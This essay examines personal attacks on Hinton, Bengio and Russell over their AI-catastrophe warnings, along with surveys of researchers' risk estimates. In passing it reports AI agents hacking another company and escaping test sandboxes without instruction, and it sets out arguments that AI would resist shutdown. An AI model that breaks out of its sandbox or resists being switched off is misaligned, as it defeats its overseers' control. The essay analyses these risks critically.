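# Rhetorical attacks on senior scientists who warn of AI catastrophe

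## The scientists, their warnings and what counts as discrediting them

Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Since 2023, several of the scientists who built modern AI have warned the public about it. Some critics dispute their argument, saying that AI systems cannot do what the warnings suppose or that ordinary engineering will contain these systems. Critics also target the scientists themselves, saying that they are speaking outside their field, are old or feel guilty, stand to gain from alarm, or have been wrong before. Both kinds of criticism often appear in the same interview, and it takes some care to tell them apart.

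### The scientists

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, spent his career on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard way to make those adjustments. In 2012 a network he built with two students won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field turned to the technique. He then worked at Google for a decade, and one of those students, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI and served as its chief scientist (Fortune, 2024). Hinton was a vice president at Google when he resigned in 2023 and began to speak about the dangers of AI, according to Alpañés (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*.

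He argues that AI systems are close to being able to develop their own successors without human help, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that this could soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A superintelligence that saw humans as an obstacle to its goals "could easily get rid of us", he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He has put the chance of that outcome in the coming decades at 10% to 20%.

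*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton proposed that regulators approve AI products before release, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration. The developer would have to show that a system is safe, and independent assessors would check the evidence. He does not ask for AI development to stop. *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), an account of the same interview on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports his argument that a halt is unrealistic because the technology is too valuable in science, medicine and education, and the money behind it too strong. Kennedy places him in the "slow it down, fast" camp, which is compatible with this position because an approval process would delay releases without ending research.

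Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, worked on the same technology, and his group's research on language helped lead to today's chatbots. He began speaking publicly about catastrophic risk in 2023, when he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs. By September 2026 he was telling Agence France-Presse that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, in an interview BNN Bloomberg published as *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He is also scientific director of LawZero, which works on AI that is safe by design. According to Scott's *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026), Bengio wrote an open letter late in 2026 asking staff at the leading AI companies to consider leaving them. That is a more personal demand than any Hinton has made of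 the industry.

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, owes much of his standing to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he and Peter Norvig first published in 1995, from which a large share of AI students have learned the subject. He also began warning about AI earlier, in 2014, when he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, wrote a newspaper article against complacency about superintelligent machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. If designers give a system a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about, the system will pursue that objective anyway, and it will have a reason to resist being switched off because it cannot reach the objective once it is off. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer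 to them. In October 2023 he, Bengio and two Chinese computer scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of researchers from China and the West (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023).

All three had campaigned publicly before 2023. They had signed a letter, which TIME dates to 2016, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. But weapons that choose their own targets are a narrower worry than the loss of human control over AI as a whole, and Hinton and Bengio began warning about that broader danger in 2023.

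Yann LeCun has the same credentials as Hinton and Bengio but reaches the opposite conclusion. He developed convolutional networks, which underlie much of computer vision, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with them. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The recent cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' computers do not trouble him either. He says the agents did what their operators had asked, and he blames the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have held them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". Since the three laureates are split two to one, the Turing Award alone cannot show who is right.

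### The public record

Critics and supporters keep returning to a handful of public acts.

- May 2023: Hinton left Google.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, with Hinton and Bengio at the head of the signatories.
- October 2024: Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, jointly with John Hopfield, for work on neural networks.
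- 22 October 2025: Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.
- 13 October 2026: Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no mechanism, probability or policy. The organisation said it wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts held them. The statement's force therefore came mostly from who signed it. Many signatories worked in the industry. TIME pointed to Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, Google vice president James Manyika, and Sutskever, who was then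 still at OpenAI.

The 2025 call went further. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support (quoted in CyberScoop). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, wrote and circulated the call. Fortune (2025) reported more than a thousand signatories, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the Trump strategist Steve Bannon, so the appeal no longer rested on technical expertise alone.

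By contrast, the letter of October 2026 came from scientists and was based on recent events. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without any human telling them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google then made similar disclosures about their own models. The signatories wrote that without immediate changes, future incidents would be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that in the short term they demanded strong sandboxes for any model capable of cyberattacks, including airgapping, which means disconnecting the model from the internet. They also wanted independent oversight and a registry of serious incidents, eventually open to the public. Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*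 (2026) reports that six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures a month earlier, with no formal means of enforcement, and that the scientists argued voluntary commitments were not enough. The signatories came from 34 countries. Reuters put their number at around 400, while an Agence France-Presse report of the same day, in Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), put it at 225.

LeCun did not sign. He thinks the incidents were engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. He and the signatories largely agree on the immediate remedy, since both blame bad sandboxes. They disagree about whether governments must compel companies to build better ones, and whether a model escaping a test environment today is any evidence about losing control of a much stronger one later.

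### Messenger credibility and ad hominem

Messenger credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker. Psychologists usually divide it into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness, a division that goes back to Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale in the early 1950s. Expertise means that the audience thinks the speaker is in a position to know, and trustworthiness means that it thinks the speaker will report that knowledge honestly. A speaker can have either without the other. For example, an audience may think a surgeon knows a lot about an implant but distrust her recommendation because the manufacturer pays her to make it. Critics who say that Hinton understands neural networks but not economics are attacking his expertise, while critics who say that a company founder talks up danger to attract investors are attacking the founder's trustworthiness. Because credibility depends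 on the audience's perception, an accomplished liar can have a great deal of it.

An ad hominem is an argument that uses facts about a person to dispute that person's claim. To illustrate its main forms, suppose a retired engineer warns a town that the cables of its bridge are corroding.

The abusive form attacks her character: "She is a crank, so the cables are fine." A circumstantial ad hominem points to her interests or situation, such as money, employer or career: "She sells cable inspections, so the cables are fine." The charge of hypocrisy, which logicians call tu quoque, contrasts her conduct with her words: "She drives over that bridge every morning, so the cables are fine." Guilt by association uses the reputation of the people or funders around her: "The group that prints her leaflets wants to ban cars, so the cables are fine." The closely related genetic fallacy is to judge a claim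 false because of where the belief came from: "A bridge that she designed fell down and she never forgave herself, so the cables are fine."

All five fail because the state of the cables does not depend on who reports it, but some would be reasonable with a more modest conclusion. "She sells cable inspections, so the town should ask a second engineer" is sensible advice. "She is a crank" could also be worth hearing if it were shorthand for a long history of false alarms, though a label usually leaves such details out. "Doomer", a dismissive word for someone who thinks AI catastrophe likely or possible, is the common label in this dispute, and Hinton has told an interviewer that he is not one.

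### When a fact about the speaker is relevant

The difference between the rash conclusion and the modest one can be put in numbers. Let the town begin with a 10% suspicion that the cables are corroding, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that the engineer would raise the alarm 80% of the time if they were corroding and 10% of the time if they were sound. Her warning is then eight times as likely in the bad case as in the good one. By Bayes' rule the town multiplies its odds by that ratio:

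(1/9) × (0.8/0.1) = 8/9, a probability of about 47%.

If the town then learns that she earns a fee for every alarm and would raise one 80% of the time whatever the state of the cables, the ratio falls to 1 and the probability goes back to 10%, but no lower. Proof that a speaker would have issued a warning regardless makes the warning uninformative, so the listener has to rely on whatever other evidence there is. A critic who shows that a scientist has a motive to exaggerate has therefore given a reason to disregard the warning, but no evidence of safety.

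Listeners also depend on the speaker to different degrees. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous because a Nobel laureate said so is relying on testimony, and has good reason to ask whether the laureate is competent on this question and what he stands to gain. A listener who can judge each step of Russell's argument about fixed objectives has much less reason to ask, because the steps hold or fail regardless of Russell's motives. That listener still has some reason to ask, because a speaker with a stake in the conclusion may leave out contrary evidence, and few listeners know a field well enough to notice.

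Most of the public and most legislators rely at least partly on expert testimony. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman named five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their past record. Four of the five concern people, and it is not fallacious to ask about them. Much of the criticism of Hinton and Bengio falls under one of these headings, so naming a fallacy is not enough to dismiss it.

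The two best-known documents differ in how much they depend on who signed them. The 2023 statement lists names but gives no argument, so the signatories' competence and their stakes in AI companies are central to assessing it. The 2026 letter cites incidents that the companies themselves disclosed, so a reader can judge whether the proposed remedies fit those incidents without knowing who signed.

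A workable rule is to ask first whether a criticism would keep its force against an anonymous author. If it would, it is an objection to the argument, and answering it takes a better argument. If it wouldn't, it can still be a fair question about testimony, provided it points to something checkable that would bear on the scientist's competence, honesty or record on this question. The answer may favour the scientist, and it can establish only how much weight the scientist's word deserves. Any other criticism is merely an attack. The rule applies to how a critic uses a fact, so one critic may mention a scientist's employer to raise a fair question while another mentions it only to attack.

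The rule also applies to the scientists' defenders. Kennedy asks why anyone would not listen to a man who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works. That question appeals to testimony, so it is reasonable to ask whether knowing how neural networks learn makes a person good at forecasting what societies will do with them. The rule applies to those who offer reassurance, too. LeCun has a company to build, and Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. Anyone reassured by them has the same reason to ask about interests as anyone alarmed by Hinton. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports Huang saying of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong". Whether or not that is true, it is a fair kind of criticism, because a novice can check a record of prediction.

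LeCun makes all three kinds of criticism within a few paragraphs of his interview with Forlini. His point about leaky sandboxes is an objection to the argument, and its merit doesn't depend on who makes it. He also said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement and donor network that funded early work on AI risk. That raises a fair question about their testimony, if someone goes on to show whom the agenda influences and how. He then called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "completely deluded", and later "crazy". Neither word identifies a mistake in Amodei's arguments or gives a listener anything to check.

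## The charge of speaking outside their expertise, and surveys of AI researchers

Some critics say that building neural networks does not qualify Hinton or Bengio to judge what AI will do to society, or whether it has a mind. LeCun has argued almost the opposite, that the people who fear advanced AI are rarely the ones who build it. Both charges raise a fair question about the scientists' competence, and surveys of AI researchers provide part of the answer.

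### What the critics say

After Hinton won the Nobel Prize in late 2024, Paris Marx, the Canadian technology critic who writes the newsletter Disconnect, argued in a *Toronto Star* column that Hinton deserved recognition for his research, but that this "doesn't mean we also need to turn to him for answers" about AI's wider consequences. Marx worried that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as AI's damage to the environment and its use against marginalised groups. When CNN asked Hinton about such harms in May 2023, he said they "weren't as existentially serious". Marx has a point here, because ranking a present harm against a possible future one requires judgement about values and institutions, and studying neural networks gives Hinton no special authority on either. His failed forecast about radiologists also suggests that he can misjudge a profession he doesn't know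 well.

The charge about minds is more technical. Marx reports that many researchers think Hinton has fallen for the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see human traits in a computer program, named after a 1960s chatbot. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, makes a version of this objection in Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, written after he heard Hinton speak in Toronto in October 2025. Hinton imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts a prism in front of the lens, and the arm points the wrong way. Once told about the prism, the chatbot replies that it had the "subjective experience" of the object being off to one side. Hinton says the chatbot would be using those words exactly as people do. Salvaggio responds by imagining a bicycle that fails to change gear on a hill. If a language model attached to the gears printed an apology for thinking it was on flat ground,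 the message would describe the failure without giving anyone reason to think that the bicycle had a mind.

That objection would apply equally to an anonymous author, so it is an objection to Hinton's argument. Salvaggio even says that Hinton's knowledge of how the systems work is sound. But the warning about catastrophe does not depend on consciousness. Russell's argument about fixed objectives requires only a system that pursues its objective effectively. Salvaggio also holds that language models do not think and only put words where they are statistically likely. This would matter a great deal if it limited what the models can do, but by July 2026 Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, was reporting that AI agents could find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software.

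Salvaggio also complains that people in the Toronto audience took the coming of superintelligence for fact "based on Hinton's word alone". This complaint is well founded, because Hinton's research does not justify deferring to him on a question in the philosophy of mind.

LeCun bases the charge on practical experience. In the spring of 2023, as quoted by the pseudonymous essayist jai, he called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans in all areas) are "rarely the people who actually build AI models". He compared this to designing jet engines, telling Time that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways a turbojet could blow up, while designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise". In June 2023 he told a press event in Paris that the idea of a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous".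 *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports him saying that people were anxious because they could not picture how a technology that does not yet exist could be safe.

Taylor's article also has a figure that fits LeCun's suspicion. At a Yale summit that week, 42% of 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, who do not build AI models, said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. LeCun's jet comparison is weaker because, as Time's editors noted under his answer, aviation became safe by trial and error. That method works when society can survive the errors, and Hinton and Bengio doubt that it could survive them with a superintelligence.

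Critics could also compare Hinton with Nobel laureates who endorsed unsound ideas outside the work that earned them the prize, a tendency jokingly called "Nobel disease". The usual examples are Linus Pauling, who promoted large doses of vitamin C against cancer, and Kary Mullis, who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Marx did not make the comparison, even in a column about Hinton's prize. Salvaggio came closer when he called Hinton "a Nobel-Prize-winning scientist who, despite his wits" could be persuaded by a machine's language, but he did not use the term either.

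The comparison to "Nobel disease" would fit Hinton badly. He left Google and began his warnings 17 months before he won the prize, and they concern the technology he won it for. Bengio has no Nobel Prize. Using the term also assumes that the laureate is wrong. Clinical trials showed that Pauling was wrong about cancer, but nothing comparable has settled the question about AI. People who tell stories about laureates who embarrassed themselves also don't count those who spoke outside their field and turned out to be right.

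### Why the charges conflict

A critic cannot consistently use both Marx's charge and LeCun's against Hinton. If building neural networks gives a person no authority on the danger, it does not matter whether the people who worry have built them. If it does, Hinton has as much authority as almost anyone alive.

A critic could consistently hold that a competent judge of AI risk must both have built AI systems and understand society, but that standard disqualifies LeCun as well. He told the Paris audience that if developers realise a system is not safe, "you just don't build it". This is a prediction about how companies will behave under competition, and his research on computer vision does not help him make it.

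Some current builders also warn about AI, so the warning does not depend on whether Hinton, who left Google in 2023, still counts as a builder. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they ask the US government to support international tools for deliberately slowing it. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief science officer, and the chief scientist of Meta AI, LeCun's former employer. They also contradict LeCun's prediction about unsafe systems, because they write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

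The statement does not mention extinction, and the signatories chose to sign, so their number can't be used to estimate what share of builders agree with them. The signatures do establish that many builders are worried, including some at the top of the industry.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and claimed the opposite of what LeCun had. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out. Others in the field backed him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But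 Coxon, like LeCun, was generalising from the colleagues he had met. jai's reply to LeCun, which pointed to Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories, has the same weakness. LeCun said "rarely", and a few famous exceptions cannot refute a claim about how common a belief is. Testing that claim requires surveying a broad sample of researchers.

### The surveys of conference authors

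Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the best-known surveys of this kind, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts published the latest round in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the subtitle summarizes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The figures below come from the 2023 round, which was larger and used nearly the same questions.

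Grace describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI research venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50. The response rate was 15%, with 2,778 people taking part, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey.

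The team asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three wordings assigned at random. The first asked about future AI advances causing this outcome, the second about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, and the third about AI advances causing it within the next 100 years. The median was 5% for the first and third wordings and 10% for the second. The mean for the first wording, which 1,321 people answered, was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

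Given these figures, LeCun's "rarely" is wrong if a 10% estimate counts as serious worry. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, about 6% of those invited (0.15 × 0.38), or more than a thousand published AI researchers, would still put the risk at 10% or more. The true share is almost certainly much higher, since people ignore surveys for many reasons. If "terrified" means something stronger than a 10% estimate, the surveys do not measure it, and LeCun may be right that few AI builders feel it.

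Selection can distort such results badly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers put a version of Grace's plain question to people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their median answer was in the range of 40% to 60%. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are plainly not a random sample, though this audience also differed from AI researchers in other ways, and the organisers had altered the wording slightly.

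Grace has a good answer to the suspicion that something similar inflated her own results. She looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. Such people are unlikely to have taken part because of a strong interest in the subject. She also found smaller biases in different directions. Women were less likely than others to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

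A more serious problem is that the answers depend on how the questions are framed. The question about extinction from a failure to control AI got a higher median than the one about extinction from AI in general, even though the first outcome is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Respondents also gave an even chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance that all occupations would be automatable only by 2116, though the two questions are similar. Grace also cites a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people first read examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that the respondents who had thought most about the subject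 gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Still, the 5% shows little more than that a typical AI researcher does not dismiss the possibility of extinction.

A team of British social scientists instead let researchers describe AI's risks in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of nearly 4,000 respondents "were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios" and wrote about everyday problems in how people use AI. The team told Tech Brew (2025) that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it than the loudest public voices. Grace, whose project competes with theirs, points out that only 4% of the people the team contacted replied.

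Even taken at face value, the British results do not contradict hers. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation when asked about their main worries. Together the two surveys suggest that most AI researchers regard catastrophe as possible but not as their main concern. Hinton and Bengio therefore agree with most of their colleagues that the danger exists, but give it more weight.

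Researchers at the leading companies may be closer to them than academics are. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 prominent researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the pattern is the reverse of what LeCun's remark would suggest. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A person can want that for reasons unrelated to extinction, so the result is only indirect evidence about the danger they perceive.

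### The mirror-image charge against the sceptics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has accused the other side, the sceptics of AI risk, of lacking expertise. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) sorts them into types. "Non-Experts" comment without training in AI safety, and his examples are psychologists, web developers and "professional atheists". "Wrong Experts" are accomplished AI researchers who specialise in something else, such as computer vision. He writes that a person who knows everything about cement does not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. Some sceptics are "Ignorant of Literature", and others have met only weak versions of the argument for AI risk. He adds that members of sceptics' societies are inclined to doubt by profession, and that many people in the industry have careers and stock options that depend on nobody obstructing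 AI development.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested the charge of ignorance with a survey. Field turned the main objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts into survey statements, grouped them under Yampolskiy's categories, and emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. About 10% (111 people) replied. Most of the safety researchers among them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study.

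Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, then how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The survey found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

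The respondents who knew least about the safety ideas were the least concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

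However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The direction of causation is also unclear, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt that reading is the cause. Each participant read one of four passages, among them an essay by Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction, and none of the passages changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. But one short passage may be too little to change opinions, and only 87 people reached this part of the study.

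Someone can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. People in AI safety coined or popularised much of this vocabulary, so testing it partly measures who belongs to their circle.

LeCun could find some support in the same data. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, and this has to count against them if gaps in knowledge count against the sceptics. People working in industry also agreed a little more than academics that the risks are overstated, though with fewer than 20 industry respondents, that difference may be due to chance. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

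### One standard for both sides

Yampolskiy's point about cement is correct, and it applies to Hinton as well as LeCun. Inventing methods for training neural networks doesn't make either of them an expert on AI safety. By this standard, Bengio has a better claim to expertise because he now directs safety research at LawZero.

Yet the rule cannot mean that only safety researchers should be heard. Many people enter that field because they already think the danger is real, so their agreement partly reflects who chose to join. Yampolskiy relies on this agreement when he writes of a "scientific consensus" and borrows terms from the dispute over climate denial, although he concedes that the evidence is weaker for future superintelligence than for existing systems. He also lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among biased objections, but if that majority existed, it would be evidence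 of the same kind as the consensus he cites.

It is fairer to judge a person's expertise separately for each step of the argument. Hinton and LeCun are both well placed to judge what neural networks can learn, though they disagree about it. Safety researchers know more about how a system's goals might diverge from its designers' intentions. Economists, political scientists and historians have more to say about whether companies and governments would react in time. On that question, neither Hinton's pessimism nor LeCun's confidence deserves special weight.

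No group has demonstrated expertise in the final step, estimating the overall probability of catastrophe. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had the chance to learn from feedback. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but nobody has had such feedback on predictions of human extinction. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes its survey respondents as experts in AI research who have no particular skill in forecasting. This lack of demonstrated forecasting expertise limits the weight of Hinton's judgment about the size of the risk, and equally that of LeCun's claim that there is nothing to worry about.

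## The charges of guilt and old age, and the scientists' own accounts

Hinton and Bengio worked on neural networks for decades before warning the public that the technology could end in catastrophe. Both changed their minds within a few months in 2023. Some critics attribute the warnings to remorse, to vanity disguised as remorse, or to an old man's wish to make amends while he can.

These answers try to explain why the scientist speaks out instead of addressing whether he is right. C. S. Lewis mocked this habit in the 1940s with an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovers as a small boy that he never needs to refute anyone. He assumes that his opponent is wrong and then explains how the man came to be mistaken. Lewis called this "Bulverism", and it is a form of the genetic fallacy. The explanation may describe the opponent accurately, but it explains a mistake only if someone has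 first shown that there is one.

### The guilt charge in print

The best-known version comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*. After arguing that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is not alive, he calls the opposing view so extreme that he will question its supporters' motives, which he says he would "normally not do". He recalls that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agonised in public about his role, and that the mathematician John von Neumann replied, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen suggests that confessing guilt is the most dramatic way to advertise the importance of one's work without seeming to boast.

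The passage names no AI scientist, but shortly before it Andreessen writes that some believers in killer AI are "actual innovators of the technology". His essay also links to the *New York Times* story about Hinton's departure from Google.

He cites as evidence a "mismatch between the words and actions" of the people who warn about AI while building and funding it. That may fit a chief executive who talks of extinction and trains a larger model every year, but it does not fit Hinton, who had left Google five weeks before the essay appeared. The comparison with Oppenheimer also undermines Andreessen's argument. Von Neumann's joke about claiming credit for the sin assumes that the bomb worked. If Hinton resembles Oppenheimer, he helped to build something very dangerous, which Andreessen denies.

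The comparison predates Andreessen's use of it. According to NextDraft's *Sweet Surrender*, Hinton himself used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked about his work, saying that scientists pursue whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about the consequences afterwards. Sympathetic journalists have also made the comparison. When Hinton won the Nobel Prize, Fortune (2024) likened him to Oppenheimer and to Alfred Nobel, who is said to have founded the prizes because he was distressed at being remembered for dynamite.

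Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, made the charge from the opposite side of politics. In the week of Hinton's departure, Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'* quoted her calling his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" that gave him "the glow of [his] penitence". Whittaker had organised Google employees against a Pentagon drone contract, and says the company then forced her out, which it denies. Google later dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its work on AI ethics. Her complaint is that Hinton, a senior figure at the company, supported none of the three.

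Binoy Kampmark, who lectures at RMIT University in Melbourne, told readers to examine Hinton's motives and accused him of "preening himself with some heavy self-promotion". He thought Hinton's failure to criticise AI while at Google undercut his sincerity. But Kampmark did not think Hinton felt very guilty, and predicted that he would sleep soundly. The linguist Emily Bender told Marx, as Disconnect reports, that people like Hinton would rather fight an "imaginary sci-fi villain" than look at their own role in present harms.

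So Hinton's critics disagree about whether he enjoys his guilt, hardly feels any, or is running away from it. Whittaker's and Bender's views can be combined into a coherent account, in which Hinton repents of a harm that will never happen because this is easier than facing the harms that have already happened. But that account assumes the future harm is imaginary, which is the point in dispute.

Whittaker's complaint about Google is more substantial, since anyone can check whether Hinton spoke up for his colleagues. If he did not, that is some evidence that he was unwilling to take risks for other people, but weak evidence that his later warning was insincere, because in 2020 he still thought superintelligence was decades away. Leaving Google was less of a sacrifice than some headlines implied. He told Zhao (2025) that he was 75 when he left and had always planned to retire.

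### What Hinton says changed his mind

Hinton's own explanation is mostly technical. He had spent his career trying to make computer models learn as the brain does, and had assumed that the brain learned better. In May 2023 he told the *Guardian* that he had realised only "very recently" that the big models were "actually much better than the brain" (Fortune, 2023).

His main reason was how digital systems share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, called weights. Engineers can load the same weights onto a thousand machines, let each learn from different data, and then average the changes, so every copy benefits from what the others learned. People cannot do this, because no two brains are wired alike and one brain's connection strengths would be useless in another. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the pupil has to work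 out from them what to change in his own head.

Bengio credits Hinton with this argument and gives a figure of 39 bits per second for human speech. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Transmitting them would take about 13,000 years by speech and 40 seconds over a network link at 400 gigabits per second. This comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, since weights store knowledge inefficiently and a sentence can draw on what the listener already knows, but the gap would remain large even after considerable correction.

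Hinton also told *MIT Technology Review* that language models knew far more than any one person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, and he took this as a sign that they might have a better learning algorithm. A sceptic can reply that the models may know more because they have read far more than any person could.

The other part of his explanation is surprise. According to Fortune, he was alarmed partly because a chatbot could explain one of his jokes. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes him telling people to compare AI with its state five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". This simple extrapolation could have proved wrong if progress had stalled.

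LeCun, who worked with Hinton as a young researcher and rejects his conclusions, gives much the same account of Hinton's change of mind. He told Time in 2023 that "Geoff believes LLMs are smarter than I believe they are", referring to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He said Hinton was also more optimistic about how these models might lead to human-level AI, and so realised "all of a sudden" that superintelligent machines were something to worry about. LeCun did not mention guilt or age. He has known Hinton for decades and has reason to find fault with the warning, so his account is better evidence of why Hinton changed his mind than a guess by someone who has only read the interviews.

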